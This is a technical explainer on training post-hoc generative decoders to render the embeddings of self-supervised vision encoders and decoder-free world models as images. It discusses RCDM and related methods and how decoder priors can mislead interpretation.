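# Post-hoc generative decoders: turning the internal states of self-supervised and decoder-free models into pictures

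## Why train a decoder for a model that has none?

A post-hoc generative decoder is a neural network that produces images from the internal vectors of another network, which has already been trained and cannot produce images itself. Researchers train these decoders to inspect the internal states of vision models, which turn photographs and video into vectors for other programs to use, and world models, which predict how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Many models of both kinds never produce images. Their predictions, and the plans that robots make from them, are only lists of numbers, which a decoder turns into images that a person can look at.

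An encoder is a network that maps an input, such as a photograph, to a vector or a grid of vectors, called the input's embedding. An embedding is "pooled" if a single vector represents the whole image. Other encoders divide the image into small squares and return a vector for each, producing a grid called patch features. Pooling can compress an image severely. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small world model that reduces a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, to a vector of 192 numbers. A world model's internal state is called a latent, whether the model encoded it from a real observation or predicted it.

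Most of the encoders discussed here come from self-supervised learning, which is training without human labels on a task that the data itself supplies, such as predicting a hidden part of an image from the rest. Users commonly then freeze the encoder's weights and fit something smaller on top. In the standard test, researchers fit a single linear layer to the frozen embeddings of ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs, and count how often it predicts the right category. A high score shows that the category is easy to read from the embedding, but gives little evidence of whether the embedding also holds details such as the colour of the wall behind a dog. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) argued in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* that classification scores give a narrow view of what an encoder retains, and built a diffusion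 decoder to show more of it.

### Three kinds of model without a decoder

The first family learns by matching views. A program takes a photograph, makes two altered copies by cropping, rescaling or shifting the colours, and trains the encoder to give both copies nearly the same embedding. An encoder could do this perfectly by returning the same vector for every image, but it would be useless. Each method therefore adds something to prevent this failure, known as collapse, such as a penalty that pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart. DINO, a widely used encoder, belongs to this family. Training never compares pixels, so it produces no network that could draw an image.

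A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts embeddings from other embeddings. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, the version for still images. For each training image the procedure picks four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of the picture, and one large context block from which it cuts away any overlap with the targets. The encoder processes the context alone. A second network, the predictor, receives the context's embedding together with the positions of the missing patches and outputs a guess at their patch features. The correct answers come from a target encoder, a slowly updated average of the main encoder, which processes the whole image. Training then reduces the squared distance between guess and answer:

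$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \in B_i} \lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of target blocks, $B_i$ is the set of patches in block $i$, $s_j$ is the target embedding of patch $j$, and $\hat{s}_j$ is its predicted embedding. The loss is computed entirely in embedding space.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to more than a million hours of video. A JEPA becomes a world model when its predictor also receives an action. LeWorldModel, for example, predicts the next frame's embedding from the current embedding and the robot's action. To plan, it produces a rollout for each of many candidate action sequences by feeding its own predictions back in. It then keeps the sequences whose final predicted embedding is closest to the embedding of a goal image.

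Value-equivalent agents are trained with fewer constraints on their latents. MuZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without access to their rules, has three learned functions, listed in the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One maps observations to a latent state, one predicts the next latent state and the reward after an action, and one predicts from the latent state a value (the expected future reward) and a policy (which moves look promising). Training requires only that the reward, value and policy predictions be accurate. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, states that the hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation and need not match the true state of the environment. Two screens that look different but require the same moves and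 lead to the same rewards could in principle share a latent. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control tasks such as robot movement, combines reward and value losses with a consistency loss, according to the summary by Nhu, Son and Lin in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025). A loss of that kind trains the predicted latent to match the encoding of the next observation, so TD-MPC2 resembles a JEPA in that respect.

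### The case against predicting pixels, and Dreamer's case for it

Designers leave the decoder out because predicting pixel detail takes a lot of computation and much of that detail is irrelevant to the task. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field of grass. A model that predicts pixels has to place every blade, even though no one could foresee where each will be and a robot does not need to know. Nhu and colleagues also cite computation and irrelevance to explain why TD-MPC2 has no decoder.

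Training without a decoder saves computation. I-JEPA's largest standard encoder took under 1,200 GPU hours to train, less than a tenth of the computation of a masked autoencoder of equal size, which learns by filling in hidden patches pixel by pixel. I-JEPA also scored higher on the linear ImageNet test, 79.3 per cent against 77.2. During planning, a model that compared pictures would have to generate them at every decision. On one of its tasks, LeWorldModel tries 300 action sequences per round for up to 30 rounds before the robot moves, and each sequence would need a picture of its outcome.

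It is less clear whether a pixel loss does active harm. When Maes and colleagues added one to LeWorldModel, its success rate at Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, fell from 96 to 86 per cent, though the spread between runs (about 3 and 8 points) makes the size of the drop uncertain. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) also found that performance fell when they let the decoder's loss reach the predictor in *DINO-WM*, a world model that predicts the frozen patch features of DINO's successor, DINOv2.

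The main counterexample is Dreamer, a line of agents that learn to act inside a world model that has a decoder from the start. In the third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the encoder compresses each frame $x_t$ into a state $z_t$, a recurrent network carries a memory $h_t$ of what came before, and the decoder must reproduce the frame from both. The reconstruction loss, $-\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t)$, trains the encoder and decoder together, so the decoder shapes the latent that it decodes. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that all information about the observation therefore has to pass through the hidden state. When Hafner and colleagues cut off different learning signals on 14 tasks, they found that Dreamer depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on reward and value.

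A later experiment suggests that reconstructing pixels is only one way to meet that need. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) tested variants of Dreamer on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft whose score rewards the discovery of new achievements. Dreamer's published score was 14.5 per cent. Removing reconstruction gave a score of 3.2 per cent, and replacing it with a JEPA-style prediction of the next embedding gave 16.2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original, although total reward was somewhat lower (9.8 against 11.7). So a decoder-free model can match Dreamer's score, at least in this game, if something else forces its latents to be informative.

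Dropping the decoder still makes a model's predictions harder to inspect. Dreamer's users can watch its predictions as video. Given five frames of a maze and a list of actions, the model draws the next 45 frames. Users of a decoder-free planner have only the objective it minimizes, which *LePlanner* (2026), a study of one such controller, calls "a distance between vectors no one can look at". If the distance is small but the robot misses the block, an engineer cannot tell from the number alone whether the model mispredicted the block's position or never represented its angle.

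### Adding a decoder afterwards

A post-hoc decoder restores the view without changing the model. The recipe is short. Train the model and freeze it, run it over a set of images, and store each embedding beside the image it came from. Then train a new network to go from the first to the second. In DINO-WM the decoder $q$ minimizes

$$\lVert q(z_t) - o_t \rVert^2, \qquad z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t),$$

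where $o_t$ is the observed frame. The practice has become common for JEPA world models, which, as *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) remarks, have no generative component of their own.

Such a decoder is post-hoc because the training procedure prevents the decoder's error from changing the encoder. Neural networks learn by gradients. The software computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. By default, this computation would run backwards from the decoded picture through the decoder and into the encoder. *H-JEPA* (2026), a world model with several levels of latents, prevents this by freezing the model and detaching the latents, so that the software treats them as constants. *WoMAP* (2025), a world model for finding objects, likewise keeps its decoder's gradients out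 of every other component.

Without the barrier, the decoder's loss would change the encoder to make pictures easier to reconstruct. The embedding would regain details that the original model had discarded, so the pictures would show what the altered model encodes instead of the original. The model's performance might also change, as the Push-T result suggests.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) shows what an isolated decoder can reveal. Its world contains one small triangle with a position and an orientation, and the encoder is trained to favour whatever the agent's actions control. When the agent controlled nothing, the embedding collapsed, and the decoder returned the same average pattern for every frame. When the agent could move the triangle but not turn it, the decoder drew a blurred, nearly symmetric blob in the correct place. When the agent could do both, the decoder drew a sharp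 triangle pointing the right way.

A regression decoder trained on squared pixel error gives one output per embedding, and the output that minimizes this error is the mean of all images that share the embedding, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$. If the embedding doesn't specify a triangle's orientation, that mean is a triangle averaged over every orientation, which looks like a blob.

A poor decoder can also cause blur. LePlanner's decoder for a simple two-room maze reproduces unseen frames almost perfectly, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 54.8 decibels (a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy; higher is better). Its Push-T decoder does only 3.7 times better than using the average image for every frame. That is enough to locate the block and the pusher, but *LePlanner* does not treat the remaining blur as evidence about the world model. Each decoder fits the latent space of one model and the images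 of one dataset, so no single decoder works for every model and dataset.

### From one picture to many

Researchers tried to invert vision networks before any of these models existed. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) used optimization, starting from an arbitrary image and adjusting its pixels step by step until its embedding matched the target. Many meaningless pixel patterns also match, so such methods need an added penalty that favours natural-looking pictures. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained a network to perform the inversion in one pass. A second network, which learned to tell reconstructions from real photographs, pushed the results towards realism. Each run of the first method produces one picture. The second method is deterministic, as Bordes and colleagues note, so it can only produce one picture per embedding. With only one picture, a viewer cannot tell which parts of it could have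 been different for the same embedding.

A generative decoder draws several different pictures from the same embedding, and the usual tool for the purpose is a diffusion model. Its training starts by spoiling images. The program takes a real image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only static remains. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure static, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a small part of that estimate, and repeats, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. Each estimate is still an average over the possibilities, but each removal narrows the range of possible images. The process therefore ends in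 one sharp image, whereas a regression decoder would give the mean of the possible images. Starting from different static produces a different image.

To steer the result, the designer gives the network an extra input $c$, which may be a category label, a sentence or an embedding, and trains it to minimize

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The network comes to use $c$ because $c$ helps it to separate image from noise, above all at the high noise levels, where little else indicates what the picture contained. For anything that $c$ leaves open, the network has only the regularities of its training images to go on. Those regularities are the decoder's prior.

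Suppose an embedding records a dog on a lawn but nothing about the breed. A regression decoder trained on many dogs would return a brownish smear, and the blur would at least suggest that information was missing. A diffusion decoder would return a crisp terrier, perhaps with a collar, and nothing in the picture would show that the decoder had filled in the breed and the collar. The added sharpness makes it harder to tell which details come from the embedding and which come from the decoder's prior.

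## How does a diffusion model draw many images from one embedding?

Bordes and colleagues first tried the older method of adjusting pixels until the embedding matched, and got unrealistic images. They therefore set the narrower goal of sampling from $p(x \mid h)$, the distribution of natural-looking images $x$ whose embedding is $h$. Their decoder, the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM), is a diffusion network that takes the embedding as an extra input. Most of the encoders they studied were ResNet-50s, convolutional networks that reduce an image to a pooled vector of 2,048 numbers. These were trained on ImageNet with methods published in 2020 and 2021, so the findings below may not hold for newer encoders.

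### The network and its extra input

RCDM reuses ADM, the diffusion network from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021). ADM is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image in stages to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. Its layers are grouped into residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. Every block contains normalization layers, which bring the intermediate values to a standard range and can then multiply and shift them. If the multipliers and shifts depend on an embedding, the embedding influences the whole network.

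The embedding enters in two steps. A fully connected layer first compresses its 2,048 numbers to a vector $u$ of 512. Every residual block then receives $u$ through conditional batch normalization, which replaces ADM's own normalization layers:

$$\mathrm{CBN}(a)_k = \gamma_k(u)\,\frac{a_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta_k(u)$$

Here $a_k$ stands for the values in channel $k$, one of the block's feature maps, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are their mean and standard deviation over the training batch. The gain $\gamma_k$ and shift $\beta_k$ are learned functions of $u$. An embedding therefore turns some channels up and others down, but it adjusts each channel equally at every position, so the surrounding layers have to determine where each thing goes in the picture.

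Bordes and colleagues also tried ADM's built-in mechanism, which adds the condition to the vector that encodes the noise level, and saw no significant difference in the pictures. They ruled out a third option, appending the embedding to the image as extra channels, because each of the 2,048 numbers would have to be copied to every pixel and the network would run out of memory.

For each training image $x_0$, the frozen encoder $f$ computes an embedding from the clean picture, and the decoder minimizes the conditional diffusion loss with $f(x_0)$ in the place of $c$:

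$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,f(x_0))\rVert^2 .$$

ADM's training recipe, which RCDM inherits, adds a smaller loss term that trains the network to set how much randomness to use at each sampling step. To draw a picture, the program holds $h$ fixed while removing the noise. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 sampling steps in their tests of the network. Researchers need a separate decoder for each encoder layer they want to inspect.

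RCDM uses neither category labels nor classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, steers every sampling step towards a chosen category. Bordes and colleagues left guidance out because they wanted a tool for encoders trained without labels, but its absence also affects how the samples can be interpreted. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced guidance to trade diversity for fidelity, and a decoder that had given up diversity would draw similar pictures from an embedding even when the embedding did not constrain them to be similar. The same worry applies to classifier-free guidance, which trains one network to denoise both with and without the condition, so it needs no separate classifier (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

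The task is harder than it looks because each embedding $h$ is usually paired with exactly one training photograph, unlike a label such as "pug", which has many. Any variety in the decoder's samples for a single $h$ therefore has to come from generalizing across neighbouring embeddings. A decoder that had only memorized its data would return training photographs, but when Bordes and colleagues looked up the training images nearest to their samples, they found that the samples were new.

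### The reading rule and a first check on it

RCDM came with a rule for interpreting several samples drawn from one embedding. The embedding contains whatever all the samples share and has lost whatever varies greatly between them. For example, if every sample shows a dog of the same size in the same pose but the lawn changes, the encoder kept the dog's size and pose and dropped the lawn. The rule can fail because samples may also agree when the decoder's prior leaves no alternative, as a later section discusses.

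The rule makes sense only if the samples correspond to the embedding. To test this, Bordes and colleagues passed each sample back through the encoder and ranked the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set by the distance between their embeddings and the sample's. The original photograph has rank 1 if it is the closest. The last column below shows the average of the reciprocal ranks, so a value of 1 is perfect.

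| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised | 5.65 | 0.69 |

The first four encoders are self-supervised, and the last was trained on labels to classify ImageNet images. The match is almost exact for the self-supervised encoders. The samples are also closer to the original in embedding space than any training image is.

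The supervised figure may owe more to the encoder than to the decoder. Supervised training pushes all images of a category towards similar embeddings, while self-supervised training pushes different photographs apart. Where embeddings are crowded together, a tiny displacement can change which photograph is nearest. Bordes and colleagues favour this explanation, and the numbers fit it reasonably well. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 implies that more than half of the samples still ranked first or second, and ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per category, so a rank near six can easily fall among pictures of the same kind of object. The rank does not measure how much an embedding contains, because an encoder that ignores the background will return the right embedding even for a sample with the wrong background.

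### Why a neighbourhood generator would mislead

*Instance-Conditioned GAN* (Casanova, Careil and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a generator that takes self-supervised embeddings as input. The model, IC-GAN, is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The generator receives an embedding and a random vector, and it reduces the embedding from 2,048 numbers to 512 with the same kind of layer that RCDM later used. Unlike RCDM, IC-GAN is trained to match any of the 50 images whose embeddings are most similar to that of a given ImageNet photograph, so it learns to draw images from that neighbourhood rather than the particular photograph.

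That suits a tool for making varied pictures, but it would make the reading rule unreliable. If IC-GAN draws a dog in five poses from one embedding, the embedding may still specify the pose, because training rewarded the generator for drawing the neighbours' poses too. Bordes and colleagues gave RCDM and IC-GAN embeddings from the same SwAV encoder, then re-encoded the generated images. RCDM's samples landed much closer to the original embedding, and IC-GAN's varied more.

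RCDM and IC-GAN produce about equally realistic pictures. The usual score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Bordes and colleagues measured 19.0 for RCDM and 20.8 for IC-GAN, using 10,000 generated images per model. Casanova and colleagues had reported 15.6 for their best model at the same resolution under a different protocol, so RCDM's small lead is weak evidence of which generator is better.

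### Backbone and projector

Most self-supervised methods train a main network, the backbone, with a small extra network, the projector, on top. They compute the loss from the projector's output. After training, users discard the projector because the backbone's embedding works better for classification. Bordes and colleagues trained separate decoders for the backbone and projector embeddings of several encoders. The backbone embedding has 2,048 numbers in both DINO and SimCLR, while the projector embedding has 256 in DINO and 128 in SimCLR.

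Samples from the backbone barely varied. They preserved the animal's pose and size and much of its surroundings, and some nearly reproduced the photograph. Samples from the projector kept the general type of subject but changed most of the rest, and some crossed into other categories. By the reading rule, the projector discards a lot of information that the backbone retains. Linear classifiers also did better on the backbone's embeddings than on the projector's, which is consistent with this.

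In a follow-up, *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used measurements instead of pictures. They found gaps between backbone and projector of up to about 30 points, depending on the training method. They also rendered artificial scenes with controlled object rotation, floor colour, and spotlight colour and position, then used linear regression to try to predict each quantity from successive layers of a SimCLR network. The quantities were easiest to recover before the projector. This is useful support for what the decoder's pictures suggested, because a linear regression has no prior about natural images and so cannot fill in a plausible floor colour.

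Barlow Twins was an exception. Its projector outputs 8,192 numbers, more than its backbone, and samples from the two levels looked similar, though the projector was less sensitive to shifts in colour. The other projectors may therefore lose some information because they are narrow.

The split between the levels also bears on the common belief that these encoders' embeddings ignore scale and colour. The encoders are trained to give the same embedding to cropped, rescaled and recoloured copies of a photograph, which makes the belief plausible. Bordes and colleagues tested it by altering an image in one respect at a time, by shifting it vertically, zooming in or out, removing its colour or changing its hues. They computed an embedding for each altered image and drew samples from it.

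Samples from the DINO and SimCLR backbones lost their colour when the input did, and they also changed with the object's scale and the background's colour. Only the vertical shift did not affect them. Samples from DINO's projector still changed with scale but no longer reflected whether the input was in colour or what colour its background was, which is closer to what the training objective would suggest. Most of the invariance therefore arises in the projector, which users discard. The supervised encoder's embedding also carried scale and colour, but it constrained the rest of the picture much less, and its samples for a photograph of the Earth from space did not reflect the background.

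### Diagnosing an encoder from its pictures

The decoder can also help explain why an encoder performs badly. Bordes and colleagues trained an encoder with VICReg, another self-supervised method, altering the training images only by cropping them and never by changing their colours. A linear classifier on the encoder's embeddings reached 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but only about 20 per cent on new ones. Samples decoded from the embedding of a guitar photograph reproduced its colours but nothing of the guitar's shape. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so the encoder could match them by colour alone and had little need to learn anything else.

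Training a new decoder at several points in an ordinary VICReg run showed how an encoder's content develops. After one pass through the data, the embedding of a parrot produced vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five passes, the samples had better-defined shapes. In a further test, validation images that a linear classifier had labelled with the most confidence gave samples of a single category, while those it had labelled with the least confidence gave samples with no clear category in common.

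Adversarial images gave a sharper contrast between supervised and self-supervised training. An adversarial image has had its pixels changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The team started with an image of a dog and used the fast gradient sign method to push the classifier towards the label "lion". This method computes how each pixel affects the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps the attack. For the self-supervised encoders, the team attacked through a linear classifier fitted on top of the frozen network.

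With the supervised encoder, a change too small to notice switched the predicted label to "lion", and the decoder drew lions. With SimCLR and SwAV, the samples remained dogs, sometimes of another breed, until the attack was strong enough for a person to see. The lions show that the attack had moved the embedding itself into another category's region, not just changed the result of the final classification step. The experiment is weaker evidence that self-supervised encoders are more robust in general, because it relies on example pictures and a one-step attack, while stronger attacks repeat the step many times.

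### Editing the embedding

Since the decoder accepts any vector of the right length, a researcher can also change the embedding directly and look at the resulting image. Bordes and colleagues took SimCLR's embedding of a dog wearing clothes and found its nearest neighbours among the embeddings of other images. The neighbours showed similar dogs in similar settings, and only one of them wore clothes. They reasoned that the dimensions most often non-zero across the neighbours encode what the images have in common, so they set those dimensions to zero in the original embedding.

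The decoder then drew clothes of many kinds, with no dog and no trace of the original background. In a second version, the team filled the same dimensions with values from the embedding of a different, unclothed dog, and the samples showed that dog wearing clothes. A related edit to another photograph kept the dog and replaced its surroundings. The method worked less well on supervised encoders, which discard most information that doesn't help predict a category.

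The second version, which transplants values from another dog's embedding, is better evidence that these dimensions encode the dog and its setting. The resulting vector has normal values in every dimension, and we can predict definitely what the picture should show. An embedding with its most common values removed is unlike anything in the decoder's training data, and nobody can say what the correct picture for it would be. When the team deleted background dimensions in this way, the decoder produced backgrounds that they called unnatural.

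The team also blended pairs of photographs by decoding points on the line between their embeddings $h_1$ and $h_2$, given by $(1-\lambda)h_1+\lambda h_2$ with $\lambda$ running from 0 to 1. The samples combined features of both photographs, even for a pair as unlike as a pug and a cup of espresso. This shows that the decoder responds smoothly to changes in the embedding, but not that a real photograph exists for each point on the line. Adding a little random noise to real embeddings produced many realistic pictures, but also a two-headed dog and a cross between an elephant and a horse.

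### When the decoder is at fault

All these results concern images similar to the decoder's training set. Bordes and colleagues also tested the ImageNet decoder on other kinds of images, including cells under a microscope, a statue, sketches, cartoons and the photograph of the Earth. The samples shared recognizable features with the originals. The method failed on segmentation masks from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. These are flat-colour maps that mark which pixels belong to the road, to cars and so on.

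The samples were poor because the decoder could not draw the mask's layout, even though DINO's embedding contained it. Applying the rule here would wrongly suggest that the encoder had discarded the layout. The team checked by training a second decoder on Cityscapes masks while keeping the same DINO encoder, which had been trained only on ImageNet. The new decoder reproduced the masks almost exactly. A detail missing from the samples is therefore evidence that the encoder discarded it only if the decoder could have drawn it. Bordes and colleagues recommend training or fine-tuning the decoder on the kind of image it is meant to show.

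That condition matters for a comparison in *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022). A masked Siamese network (MSN) learns to produce the same embedding for a picture with many patches removed as for the complete picture. The team trained RCDM decoders for MSN and DINO on complete images, then decoded embeddings of images with 50 or 80 per cent of the patches missing. The samples from MSN kept the category and stayed close to the original image. Those from DINO were blurrier, and with 80 per cent of the patches missing they showed little except uniform background.

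The pictures probably exaggerate how much DINO lost. With 70 per cent of the patches missing, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the masked and the complete image (1 means that they point the same way) was 0.98 for MSN and 0.81 for DINO, so DINO's decoder received vectors further from those it was trained on. A linear classifier trained on DINO's embeddings of images with the same share of patches masked still reached 63.1 per cent accuracy on complete images, compared with 67.0 per cent when it was trained without masking. These measurements come from versions of the networks with larger patches than the decoded ones, so the comparison is loose, but DINO's embeddings seem to have kept much of the information about category even where the decoder drew almost nothing.

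MSN also sorts images into clusters, each represented by a learned vector called a prototype. A prototype is not the embedding of any one photograph, so there is no source image to look at. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained an RCDM decoder on the 256-number embeddings that MSN compares with its prototypes, then gave the decoder a prototype instead. They compared training on balanced batches with training on batches that each contained only a few of ImageNet's thousand categories. Samples from one prototype tended to share a category when the batches were balanced, and a shape, pose or texture when they were not. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell from 77.1 per cent with balanced batches to 59.4 per cent with unbalanced ones, so the decoder alone is unlikely to have produced the contrast.

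The team repeated the exercise on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs in which some species are far more common than others. MSN normally favours clusters of equal size. When the team changed the objective to favour a few large clusters and many small ones, the pictures generated from the prototypes went from mostly textures to recognizable kinds of birds and plants. Classification accuracy on iNaturalist rose only from 29.1 to 30.1 per cent, much less than a viewer would expect from the pictures.

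## When do agreeing samples show what is encoded, and when do they show the decoder's prior?

Bordes and colleagues treated whatever an embedding's samples share as encoded and whatever varies greatly among them as lost. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) had already proposed nearly the same rule in *Making Sense of CNNs*. If the decoder is good, great variation does show that a detail was lost. Agreement is weaker evidence that a detail was encoded, because samples also agree when the embedding doesn't specify a detail but almost every training image has it.

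### The images that share an embedding

It is easiest to start with an ideal decoder. Let $f$ be a deterministic encoder, which always returns the same embedding for the same image, and let $p(x)$ be the distribution from which the decoder's training images come. For someone who knows only that an image has the embedding $z$, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each candidate $x$:

$$p(x \mid z)=\frac{p(x)\,[f(x)=z]}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,[f(x')=z]}$$

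The bracket equals 1 if the image has the embedding $z$ and 0 if it does not. The posterior distribution over compatible images is therefore the distribution of training images, restricted to those with embedding $z$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. An ideal generative decoder draws its samples from this posterior.

The embedding's only role in this formula is to rule images out. For any two images that remain,

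$$\frac{p(x_1\mid z)}{p(x_2\mid z)}=\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)},$$

so the prior alone determines how often one appears relative to the other. If the embedding is compatible with both a common scene and a rare one, the samples will mostly show the common one.

The prior also makes the samples look like photographs. Rombach and colleagues wanted only images that are both compatible with the embedding and likely under the training distribution, which excludes adversarial images even when their embedding matches exactly. So even an ideal decoder shows only the natural-looking images among those the encoder cannot tell apart.

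An ideal decoder produces only images whose embedding is $z$, so if two of its samples for the same $z$ show different backgrounds, that single pair is enough to show that $z$ does not determine the background. Variation was ambiguous with older methods that optimize pixels. They also give different pictures from different random starting points, but *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) attributes this partly to the search, which can settle on different imperfect solutions, and partly to the details that the network discards.

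If every sample shows the same background, the encoder may have recorded it, so that no image with another background has the embedding $z$. Such images may also exist but be so rare in the training data that the decoder hardly ever produces them, and we can't tell from the samples alone which explanation is right.

### A cow on a beach

Imagine an encoder that gives every photograph of a cow the same embedding, which records "cow" and nothing else. In the decoder's training data, 90 per cent of cows stand on grass and 10 per cent on sand. A researcher encodes a cow on grass and draws eight samples. Each has a 90 per cent chance of showing grass, so all eight show it with probability $0.9^8$, about 43 per cent. When they do, applying the rule would lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the embedding records the grass.

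Drawing more samples helps, but the researcher would need 29 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing sand at least once, and 299 if 99 per cent of the cows stood on grass.

Changing the input works much better. This encoder gives a cow on a beach the same embedding, so nine in ten samples still show grass, which contradicts the photograph. With an encoder that recorded the background, every sample would show sand. The table compares the two explanations for different results, and its last column shows how many times more likely each result is if the background is encoded.

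| Photograph | Samples | Probability if encoded | Probability if left open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 of 1 shows grass | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Cow on grass | 8 of 8 show grass | 1 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Cow on sand | 1 of 1 shows sand | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Cow on sand | 8 of 8 show sand | 1 | 0.00000001 | 100 million |

One sandy sample from the beach photograph is stronger evidence than eight grassy samples from the ordinary photograph, and it would take 22 grassy samples to match it.

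As with the Cityscapes masks, the photograph must still be something the decoder can draw, so useful test inputs are uncommon in the training data but not absent from it.

The embedding "cow" does, in one sense, carry information about grass. If grass appears in 20 per cent of all training photographs but 90 per cent of those with cows, then knowing that a photograph contains a cow makes grass much more likely. A linear classifier trained to detect grass from the embedding would also use this correlation, and would score well on ordinary photographs. But the embedding stays the same when the cow is on a beach. Here, a detail is "encoded" if changing it would change the embedding.

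Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, in effect ran a real version of this example, with colour in place of the background. They converted photographs to grayscale and computed three kinds of hand-designed features, describing edges, distinctive points and texture. They then trained networks to reconstruct the original colour photographs from those features. The features cannot contain colour, yet the networks often coloured grass, trees, sky and sea correctly. The networks also left some people partly grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. Someone who did not know about the grayscale step could easily have taken the green grass as evidence that the features encode colour. The greys and wrong colours would have been a better clue to the source of the colour, because they appear where the content of the scene does not determine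 it.

### The same embedding in a regression decoder

A regression decoder does best by returning the mean of the compatible images, $m=\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]$, because for any output $g$ the expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-g\rVert^2 \mid z\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-m\rVert^2 \mid z\big]+\lVert m-g\rVert^2$$

The decoder cannot change the first term, which measures how much the compatible images differ from each other. It can make the second term zero by returning $m$.

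For the cow, the mean is 90 per cent grass and 10 per cent sand. If a typical grass pixel has red, green and blue values of (80, 140, 60) and a sand pixel (210, 190, 140), the blend is (93, 145, 68), a slightly yellowish green that a viewer would take for smooth grass. The picture would look wrong only if the split were more even. An equal blend is (145, 165, 100), a khaki that matches neither surface. A regression decoder therefore relies on its prior as much as a generative one does, and a strong prior can make its output look definite even where the embedding is ambiguous.

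Averaging also removes texture. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives the example of black and white zebra stripes. A plain grey image has half the Euclidean error of the correct stripes shifted sideways by one stripe's width, so a decoder that can't determine the stripes' exact position does better by leaving them out.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) treated the amount of blur as a measure of how much the features leave out. That would be right if the trained network reached the mean of the images consistent with those features, but one of their results suggests that blur also depends on the networks. They trained encoder and decoder together, separately for each layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and reconstructed the picture from that layer. The best reconstructions came from the fourth convolutional layer,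 not the first. Everything in the fourth layer has passed through the first, so greater depth alone cannot add information about the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggested that the deeper networks had learned a better prior.

### Sharper losses and what they add

Other training losses remove the blur. A perceptual loss compares the features that a separate network computes from the output and the original, instead of their pixels. In 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox combined it with a pixel loss and an adversarial loss, which uses another network to push outputs towards realism. They also tested the effect of leaving out parts of this combination.

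Without the adversarial loss, the pictures were very noisy, because many unnatural images have the right features. Without the perceptual loss, they were sharp but showed objects that were not in the photograph, because the remaining two losses don't penalize a wrong object if the picture looks natural and roughly matches the blurry mean in colour and shape.

The perceptual loss can also affect colour. One of the comparison networks that Dosovitskiy and Brox tried had learned to ignore colour changes, and the decoder trained with it did not reproduce colours exactly. A wrong colour in such a picture might therefore come from the comparison network rather than from what the encoder under study encoded.

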